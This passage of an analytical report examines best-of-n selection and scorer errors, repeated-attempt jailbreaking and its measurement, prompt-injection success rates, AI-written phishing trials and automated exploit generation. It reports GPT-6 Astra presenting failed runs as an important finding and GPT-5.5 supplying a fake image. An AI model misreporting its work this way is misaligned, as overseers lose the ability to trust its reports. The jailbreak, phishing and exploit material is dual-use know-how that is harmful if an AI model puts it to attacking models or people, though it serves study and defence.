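The problem came from 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't rank. When a program ranked all 300 pairs by their true results, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When the program correctly ranked only the pairs the researcher had been able to decide, the arm never opened it. The best of many attempts are usually similar, so most of a selector's work is comparing attempts that are close in quality. People find those pairs hardest to judge, so human judgements give a scorer the least information about them.

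Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal this. The drawer scorer trained on 500 comparisons ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true quality of the plans it had to choose from. More data wasn't always enough. With 2,000 comparisons, favouring the top plans more strongly raised the drawer result from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate result from 977 to 319. Collecting comparisons of plans the program itself had produced helped most. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from such plans, the result rose from 504 to 834.

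Bakshi and Bose also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of n plans can overstate the true gain by as much as √(n − 1) times the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The apparent gain grows much more slowly with n. The best of 100 scores on a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and √99 is about 10, so an improvement is guaranteed only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than a quarter of that of the scores. For 10,000 plans, it must be less than about 4%. Real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, but the guarantee weakens as n grows.

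### Judges that prefer their own work

A language model acting as judge may favour work like its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six recent models on tasks its staff do, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A judge with the same misunderstanding could overlook the flaw and give the report a good mark.

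A model with a general preference for its own work can still rank its own attempts. If it adds the same bonus to each one, their order doesn't change, as in Wahi's example. The preference matters when the choice includes human work, or when a judge decides whether the best of n attempts has beaten a demonstrator. A biased judge could wrongly report that selection had surpassed people, so the claim needs support from human raters or a test.

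The evidence on the size of this bias is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. This finding may not carry over to research work, where a judge can share the writer's factual mistakes as well as its preferences.

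Judges can also miss faults because they lack a skill. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D design job for which GPT-5.5 supplied a fake image. Anyone who opened the project file could have seen that the image was fake, but a judge that can't reliably use the software won't check.

A judge's verdicts can also depend too much on wording. In a defect-finding system that Wahi describes, the judge approved 23.1% of the system's explanations. After an automatic change to the prompt made the system use words the judge favored, the judge approved 80.0%, although the defect reports were no more precise. Best-of-n could have a similar effect without any change to the prompt, by picking attempts that happened to use those words.

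### When more attempts help, stall or harm

More attempts help when the highest-scoring attempts are also the most likely to be good. A proof checker meets this condition because it has almost no false passes, and a thorough set of unit tests comes close on tasks the model can often do. More attempts stop helping once something passes nearly every time and the chance that an accepted answer is good has reached its limit. They make results worse when wrong answers get the highest scores, or when the easy tasks are already solved and each false pass on the hard ones does a lot of damage. The third premise, that the selector's errors don't cancel the gain, is therefore true only for some combinations of task, selector and n.

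To find out which case applies, a person or a more thorough test can check a sample of the answers the selector chooses at each of several values of n, such as 1, 10 and 100. If the share of good answers stops rising, there is little reason to make n larger. The selector's accuracy on ordinary attempts can't settle the question.

The same kind of check can also make a poor selector useful. With a p of 0.01% and an f of 1%, almost all accepted attempts are bad, but a person who inspects each one will find a good attempt after looking at about 100 on average, compared with about 10,000 without the selector. False passes then only add inspection time, as long as the person can recognise a good attempt and no harm occurs before the inspection.

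## Repeated attempts against a model's refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model's replies vary, so it may later answer a request it has refused. An automated jailbreak search makes many attempts at the same request and has a judge check each reply for a harmful answer. Safety researchers use these searches to measure how easily refusals fail. They usually report the attack success rate at n, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of n attempts gets a harmful answer. This is the same measure as coverage, with a harmful answer counted as a success.

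In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate against one 2024 model rose from under 1% with one attempt per request to 78% with 10,000. Testing each request only once would have missed nearly all of that risk.

### Predicting the rate at large n

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the attack success rate at large n from a small test. Like Kazdan and colleagues, they fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. The share of requests still resisting then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. To predict the rate at a larger number of attempts, N, they extend the share measured at n:

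success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should resist 1,000 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the share that resists by 0.1^0.3, or about one half.

Tests of this method used three attack programs, two target models and two judges, on 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts at each request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 77% at 1,000 attempts and the new one predicted 89%. The true rate was 93%.

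Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent α is fixed. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's success rate follows a bell curve, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the previous one. The table shows an invented example in which the two predictions start with the same failure rate and the same speed of decline.

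| Attempts at each request | Still resisting, fixed exponent | Still resisting, rising exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.8% |

Biroli tested the prediction on two small Qwen models, with 400 requests and 10,000 attempts at each. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. When both methods used only the first 100 attempts to predict the rest, Biroli's estimates of the share of requests with no successful attempt were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. On the smaller model, though, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point almost every request had succeeded at least once.

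Other researchers had seen failures disappear even faster at very large n. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. Once only the hardest request is left, the chance that all n attempts at it fail falls exponentially with n, as it does for any single task.

A test with thousands of requests could decide between the two accounts, because enough hard requests would remain after thousands of attempts to show whether the exponent settles at a fixed value or keeps rising. Current evidence doesn't answer this for the most capable models. Feng and colleagues checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, where the two curves may still be close. Biroli tested ten times as many attempts, but used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and adjusted the attack so that 1–5% of attempts succeeded. Most of these tests also used a method that requires access to a model's internals.

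If Biroli is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent understate the risk from a very persistent attacker. If a model would never answer some requests, both methods eventually overstate the risk.

### Judges that count failures as successes

All these rates depend on a judge, and any reply it wrongly passes counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared ways of judging eight attacks on three small open models. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Many of the replies had only rephrased the request.

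Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In Biroli's tests, the Granite Guardian judge flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful, and a stricter judge from the HarmBench project flagged 0.3%. A blind human audit of 500 replies from one of the Qwen models found that only 14% of the replies Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench judge flagged.

Granite therefore wrongly flagged about 3.8% of replies as harmful. If these false alarms were equally likely on every request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 98% of requests after 100 attempts. The HarmBench judge would be usable at 100 attempts, where the same model would appear to fail on only about 6% of requests, but not at 10,000, where it would appear to fail on nearly all of them.

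The judges also missed harmful replies. Among the replies neither judge had flagged, the audit found 3% harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Nearly all replies were in this group, so the judges may have missed more harmful replies than they caught, and the true success rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its level, because Biroli's predictions held up with either judge and when both had to agree.

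A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open models and found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which shows that the judge's inconsistency caused it. But a judge at temperature zero can still make the same mistake every time. Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Leo Schwinn and colleagues in which judges of adversarial attacks did only slightly better than chance on average.

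### A lucky reply or a better attempt

Repeated attempts can succeed because the target's replies are partly random, which requires no skill from the attacker. They can also succeed because some attempts are better written than others and a judge picks those out. Only the second case would be amplification in the sense of the four premises, where selection picks out an imitator's unusually good work.

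Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of randomness alone by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without changing the wording. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 replies per request, at their software's default temperature, the model judge found a success on 50% of the requests, compared with about 42% in an informal check by hand. In this case, a single refusal was poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

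Lowering the temperature to zero wouldn't necessarily remove this randomness from a hosted model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless questions to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

When an attempt does succeed, sending it again helps to show whether it was better or just lucky. Biroli's data allow a rough estimate, because the experiments drew many replies to each of many randomly varied versions of a request. If a version's success rate is p, the chance that one successful version works again is the average of p² divided by the average of p. Biroli's fitted values give these figures for a typical request:

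| Target | A new version works | A version that worked once works again |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.6% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4.7% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.9% | 5% |

On Gemma, a successful version was hardly more likely to work than a new one, so the judge had mostly picked out a lucky reply. On Llama and the larger Qwen model, a successful version was four or five times as likely to work as a new one. These figures rely on the lenient Granite judge, so many of the replies counted as successes weren't really harmful. Even the better versions came from random variation rather than skill. The results show that selection can find better attempts, but not that it can improve on the skill of the people a model has copied.

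An attacker who wants a single answer may not care whether an attempt worked by luck, but one who wants to reuse the attempt needs it to work reliably. An attempt that works half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of working ten times in a row. Monteuuis and colleagues found that when their searches used a stricter selector, which accepted an attempt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, the share of attempts that later passed ten more rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

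Better evidence of amplification comes from attacks in which a model writes the attempts and uses the judge's verdicts to improve them. In Monteuuis and colleagues' tests, two such attacks succeeded more often than undirected variation with up to 10,000 attempts per request. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) found a similar pattern on newer models. It tested four families of attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Fixed methods almost always failed, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8.

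These comparisons still don't isolate skill, because an adaptive search also differs from random variation in who writes the attempts, how it uses feedback and how many replies it draws. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing both the number of attempts and their arrangement reversed which of two attacks did better against the open model Vicuna. At first, one attack drew a single reply to each request and succeeded on 32% of them, while the other ran five separate searches and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers gave the first attack five replies and cut the second to one search, the success rates became 66% and 16%. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures may not hold up.

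They recommend sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack does, which would show how much of the attack's success came from luck. To show that selection had surpassed the demonstrators, a study would also need to give skilled people the same number of attempts, and none of these studies did.

### What developers report

Anthropic's best-known published results on repeated attempts measure prompt injection, a different problem from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for both problems.

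The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, from a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, and TechFeed gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

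| Model | Date of figures | 1 attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | February 2026 | 17.8% | | 78.6% (200) |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.1% | | near zero (100) |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because both come from the same newer benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become almost impossible to attack successfully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious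 instructions.

A rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts also implies a rate of at most about 13% at 100 if the attempts are independent, because each attempt then adds no more to coverage than the one before. That is far below the 63% for Opus 4.5 on its own test. The true figure is probably lower than 13%, because the easiest scenarios fail first, leaving harder ones for later attempts.

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, so an attacker who adapts could do better. In a separate coding test that VentureBeat describes, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, compared with 0.5% in the benchmark. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that rate to 2.09%. The setting also matters, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did poorly when controlling a computer.

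### Attempts that the developer can see

The fourth premise, that failed attempts do the attacker little harm, depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model receives every request, so it can watch for repeated attempts, limit them and ban accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account only about 9% of the time, and needs about 11 accounts on average instead of the one that would eventually be enough without bans.

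Developers also use classifiers, which are models that screen requests and replies. When these flag a request to Fable 5, the user visibly gets the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so someone who triggers them is no longer testing the model they wanted to attack. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also restricts who can make attempts at all. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but organisations must apply to use Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

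These measures reduce the risk from repeated attempts but don't remove it. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, though that test didn't include bans. At least some researchers can also make large numbers of attempts on a hosted model. Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, made 1,000 attempts at each request on GPT-4.1-mini with each of three attack programs, about 477,000 attempts in total.

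When people run a downloaded model themselves, nobody else sees their failed attempts, and only the cost of computing limits how many they can make. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which may be easier than making thousands of attempts. Biroli tested attacks only on open models, as did Monteuuis and colleagues, in both cases partly because of hosted services' terms of use. Their results therefore describe what happens when failed attempts carry almost no penalty.

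Attackers can also practise on a downloaded model before trying a hosted one. One of the attack programs that Feng and colleagues tested had learned from an open Llama model. Within 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on every request against a later Llama and on 75% against GPT-4.1-mini, according to the HarmBench judge. On GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than undirected variation with a single attempt, but undirected variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Limiting attempts therefore weakens simple repetition most and favours an attacker who can prepare a good first attempt in private.

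## Choosing among phishing messages

Someone who has downloaded a model can attack it thousands of times in private, but the only full test of a phishing message is to send it to a person. A language model can write another version for a few cents, but recipients are harder to replace because each one sees a message for the first time only once, and some will warn others. An attacker who wants to choose the best of many versions must therefore use up recipients or predict their reactions.

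### What the trials tested

Researchers usually measure a phishing message's success by its click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in it. In their trials, the link leads to a harmless page. A real fraudster would still have to obtain a password or a payment after the click.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and the second an email by human experts. For the third, an automated tool looked up each person online and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them an individual email. The fourth received emails from the same tool after people had checked them and corrected some. An earlier study with 112 participants,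 *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), compared GPT-4 with an expert method of writing phishing emails by hand.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 university employees. The researchers used small models on their own hardware to write individual phishing emails (spear phishing) to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and everyone else received one of two generic emails. The security company Hoxhunt has compared its AI system with its own human experts since 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives the click rates.

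| Trial | AI-written | Human experts | Generic or ordinary scam email |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 54%, or 56% with human corrections | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (by AI), 4.1% (by a person) |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | |

The rates vary so much between trials partly because the recipients differed. Czybik's university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, while Heiding's participants were expecting emails from the study.

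The tie at 54% is weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could have differed by up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote one for each person. When the researchers did this individual work by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for about four cents.

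In Czybik's trial, the human writer had the same kind of public information as the models and did more than twice as well. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, but even the low end of the likely range for their success rate, about 16%, is above the models' 10%. The models were small, so the trial doesn't show what the strongest models could do.

The researchers report that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but they could personalise emails only for staff who had information about them online, and most recipients of the generic emails had none. Among the roughly 600 people who had information online but received a generic email, about 6% clicked. Compared with that group, people who received personalised emails were about 1.7 times as likely to click.

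Hoxhunt's result is also less dramatic than it appears, because the company's AI overtook its experts without improving its own click rate. SecurityWeek reports that the AI went from 31% less effective than the experts in 2023 to 24% more effective in March 2025. According to Osterman Research, the AI's click rate went from 2.9% to 2.78% over that period. The experts' rate fell from 4.2% to 2.25%.

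### Picking by judgement

None of these trials generated many versions of a message and compared selected ones with unselected ones, though a few involved some choosing. Czybik and colleagues had GPT-4o write three generic emails and picked the one that best suited their experiment. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 101-person study, reports that the team chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet over other models because they judged its emails the most credible and relevant. No recipients took part in that choice.

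In the clearest case of selection from many drafts, Reuters (2025) had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails, and its reporters chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Fred Heiding then sent several of these to each of 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. Reuters acknowledges that this selection may have raised the click rate, but nobody received the rejected emails, so the size of any effect is unknown.

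There is little sign that selection produced a large gain. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5% per email. The share of recipients who were phished, 11%, is higher because most received more than one email. According to Reuters, the security firm Proofpoint found a success rate of 5.8% for test emails that its clients sent to their own employees. The comparison is rough because retired volunteers and office workers may react differently.

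Some researchers have used a model to choose among messages. Czybik and colleagues describe work by Qi and others in which one model revised an email until a second model no longer flagged it as suspicious. Automated filters and human raters then assessed the results, but the researchers didn't measure clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has a similar limitation. People in that study rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing samples, but their ratings don't show how they would have reacted to the emails in their own inboxes.

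### What real feedback costs

Selecting by actual clicks takes a surprising number of people. Suppose one version of a message has a true click rate of 10% and another has 12%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Heiding and colleagues used the same standards to plan their trial. For click rates p₁ and p₂, the number of recipients each version needs is roughly

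7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two standards, and the terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects the results. For rates of 10% and 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956/0.0004, about 3,800 recipients per version. Comparing two versions would take nearly everyone at Czybik's university. Testing 100 versions with equal-sized groups would take about 380,000 people.

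Even that is too few to be confident about the winner. If the researchers compared 99 versions with an equally good standard message, about five would appear different by chance. A stricter threshold to guard against this would require roughly 9,000 recipients per version.

Large differences are much easier to detect. Telling 12% from 54% takes only about 16 people per group, so a trial with 101 participants could show that tailored emails beat an ordinary scam, but it was too small to rank two good emails.

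Adaptive allocation reduces the total number of recipients by dropping poor versions early. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. Suppose 90 of the 100 versions have a click rate of 4% and the other ten have rates between 10% and 12%. About 180 recipients per version are enough to tell 4% from 12%, so a first round with 18,000 people would remove most of the weak versions. Comparing the ten best at 3,800 each would take another 38,000, for a total of about 56,000 instead of 380,000. If all 100 versions are nearly equal, though, early results can't safely rule any out, and the reduction is much smaller.

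A criminal doesn't need as much confidence in the result as a researcher does, and could use whichever version did best in a small test. Suppose the true click rates of 100 versions follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A perfect selector would find a version with a rate of about 15%. If each version were tested on only 100 recipients, or 10,000 in total, luck would affect the ranking so much that the apparent winner's true rate would average about 12.8%, which is still better than the mean.

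These calculations assume that people's reactions stay the same throughout the test, but recipients talk to each other and report what they receive. If each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting a message, there is only about a 0.6% chance that none of 100 recipients would report it, and a test on 3,800 people would produce about 190 reports. Adaptive testing also requires waiting for the results of each round, which gives defenders time to respond.

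*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing exercise with more than 13,000 emails, designed to reduce the risk that employees would warn one another. Nobody received the same template twice. Czybik and colleagues found that their university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails they sent, but they note that filtering becomes feasible once a campaign has a recognisable pattern, such as repeated sender names. Large tests give defenders more chances to find such a pattern.

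A phishing message personalised to one person's work can't be tested on thousands of other people, and sending that person several versions would reveal the attempt. Feedback from real recipients can improve the general approach, but choosing the best message for a particular person requires predicting their response.

### Predicting who will be persuaded

The best evidence on predicting reactions comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as how much higher the final ratings were than those of people who had no such conversation.

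They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Each time the model had to reply, it wrote at least 12 candidates, and the reward model picked one. This was best-of-n with a selector that had learned from real reactions.

A selector trained on reactions added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance.

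The gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It averaged 0.63 points across two studies and was close to zero in the first. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which leaves the selector less to choose from. They also note that all the candidates came from the same instructions, and that choosing among different persuasive strategies might have worked better.

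Selection also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of claims rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while the number of checkable claims rose. The reward model had learned to predict persuasion, and replies packed with information were persuasive even when some of it was false.

The experiment included no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that selection took a model past them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers at persuading people to give away some of a £1 bonus. The model raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did. It followed a single strategy that the researchers had chosen in advance. The result shows that a current model can outdo professionals at persuading people to give away small sums, but it doesn't show that selection among replies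 is the reason.

#### From opinions to fraud

A selector trained to predict changes of opinion may choose badly when the goal is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in one study that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. People who learned more changed their opinions more but were no more likely to sign.

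A selector also has less material to choose from in an email than in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Their participants were paid and knew they were in a study, whereas a phishing email has to get past a filter and a busy reader's suspicion. Frauds that involve weeks of conversation are closer to the experiment, and a selector might help more there, but building one would first require thousands of conversations with known outcomes.

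An untrained judge needs no such records, but it seems a poor substitute. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones from the same discussions and asked eight models to judge each reply separately. The models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

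One of the judges, GLM-4.7, accepted about 38% of the replies that had worked and 27% of those that hadn't. If 10% of a large pool of arguments would work, about 14% of those it accepted would work. Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help, because they agreed with one another much more than with the people. For instance, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to new material. Using such a judge to choose the best of a very large number of messages also risks over-selection.

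### Reaching more people

An attacker can run a successful mass phishing campaign without choosing among messages. One mediocre message sent to enough people will probably reach somebody who is tired, distracted or expecting something similar. The coverage formula applies, with recipients in place of attempts. The table uses click rates from Czybik's trial and assumes that recipients react independently.

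| Recipients | Generic AI email (3.7%) | Personalised AI email (10.0%) | Personalised by a person (24.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 53% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 98% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Better writing matters most when an attacker needs a click from one particular person, such as the finance director, because they can't make up for a weak message by sending it to others. Real feedback is also least available in that case. An attacker who needs one click from anybody in a large organisation gains almost nothing from better writing.

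Some people are also easier to fool than others, and a longer list of recipients contains more of these people, regardless of how well the message is written.

Sending more messages can also take less effort than selecting the best one. In the earlier example, testing 100 versions on 10,000 people raised the click rate from 10% to about 12.8%. Sending the winner to another 10,000 people would produce about 280 more clicks than an average version would. The attacker could get the same gain without a test by sending an average version to 2,800 more people. Selection is worthwhile only when the remaining list is very long or the attacker is running out of people to contact.

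AI can produce personalised phishing emails cheaply in large numbers, so one attacker can achieve more even when each email is worse than a skilled person's. In Czybik's trial, the human writer got 24 clicks from nearly 12 hours' work. The models' emails were less than half as effective, but they got 330 clicks and cost less than three cents each.

Reports of actual fraud mostly describe this use of AI. In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to commit fraud on a larger scale, according to Reuters. Three former forced labourers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said people were using Claude to make their messages more believable.

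Hoxhunt's figures suggest a sudden increase in AI-written phishing. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that AI wrote under 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025. The share peaked at 56% in December and declined slightly in early 2026. Hoxhunt sells anti-phishing training, and its figures depend on recognising which messages a model wrote.

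None of these accounts describes criminals generating many versions and measuring which works best. Heiding and Lermen warn that attackers could do this with small pilot groups before a larger campaign. A small pilot could weed out messages that almost nobody falls for but would rank the rest poorly. Some groups may already be doing this unnoticed, because investigators rarely see the drafts that criminals discard.

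## Exploit attempts checked by running them

An attacker can test exploits on a private copy of the target software, where failed attempts don't alert anyone and a program can restore the copy after each one. The result is easy to check, because a working exploit makes something happen that the software should prevent. This makes exploits much better suited to selection than phishing messages.

### Two conditions and an exception

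In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to develop exploits may soon depend on how many tokens it can process, not how many hackers it employs. He set two conditions for this:

1. An AI agent can search for solutions without human help. It needs somewhere to work, suitable tools and enough skill to learn from its results, so that more tokens let it explore more possibilities.
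2. A verifier can confirm a solution accurately, quickly and without a human.

The first condition supplies good attempts, and the second supplies a selector that can recognise them and rarely makes mistakes.

Heelan tested the idea with agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Another of his agents had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and he had these agents write exploits for it in six scenarios with different goals and defences. They produced more than 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

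Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. Heelan had four agents working on it at once, so the full cost was closer to $150.

His verifier checked for an effect that QuickJS can't produce in normal use. In some scenarios, it waited for a network connection that the program can't ordinarily make, and counted the exploit as successful if the connection arrived. A check like this almost never passes a failed exploit.

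QuickJS is an easier target than a web browser. Heelan estimates that the equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox have ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. The agents' exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences, as human experts' exploits usually do, but they combined these gaps in new ways. Heelan couldn't find a written example of GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest task, though he thought some professionals might already know it.

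Private practice is less useful when the search has to happen on a live system. Heelan's examples are getting into a network, moving around inside it, staying there and stealing data. One wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. He compares this to the work of engineers who keep online services running, since an agent that deletes a live database can't simply try again. If companies began selling agents that fully automate those engineers' jobs, he would take it as a sign that similar models could carry out live intrusions.

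Suppose an intrusion takes 30 actions, and each has a 2% chance of alerting someone who stops it. The attacker succeeds about 55% of the time. Halving the risk of each action to 1% raises the success rate to 74%. The attacker therefore gains a lot by being more careful, but may not be able to make extra attempts.

Tests by Irregular, which evaluates models' hacking abilities, fit this exception. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had an average success rate of 100% on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges in avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested earlier systems on simulated networks and found that the systems left warning signs when the target had defences and that their results varied greatly from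 run to run.

### Finding flaws is harder to check

Someone has to find a flaw before writing an exploit. A report of a flaw is only a claim about the code, and an expert may need to study the code to decide whether the claim is true.

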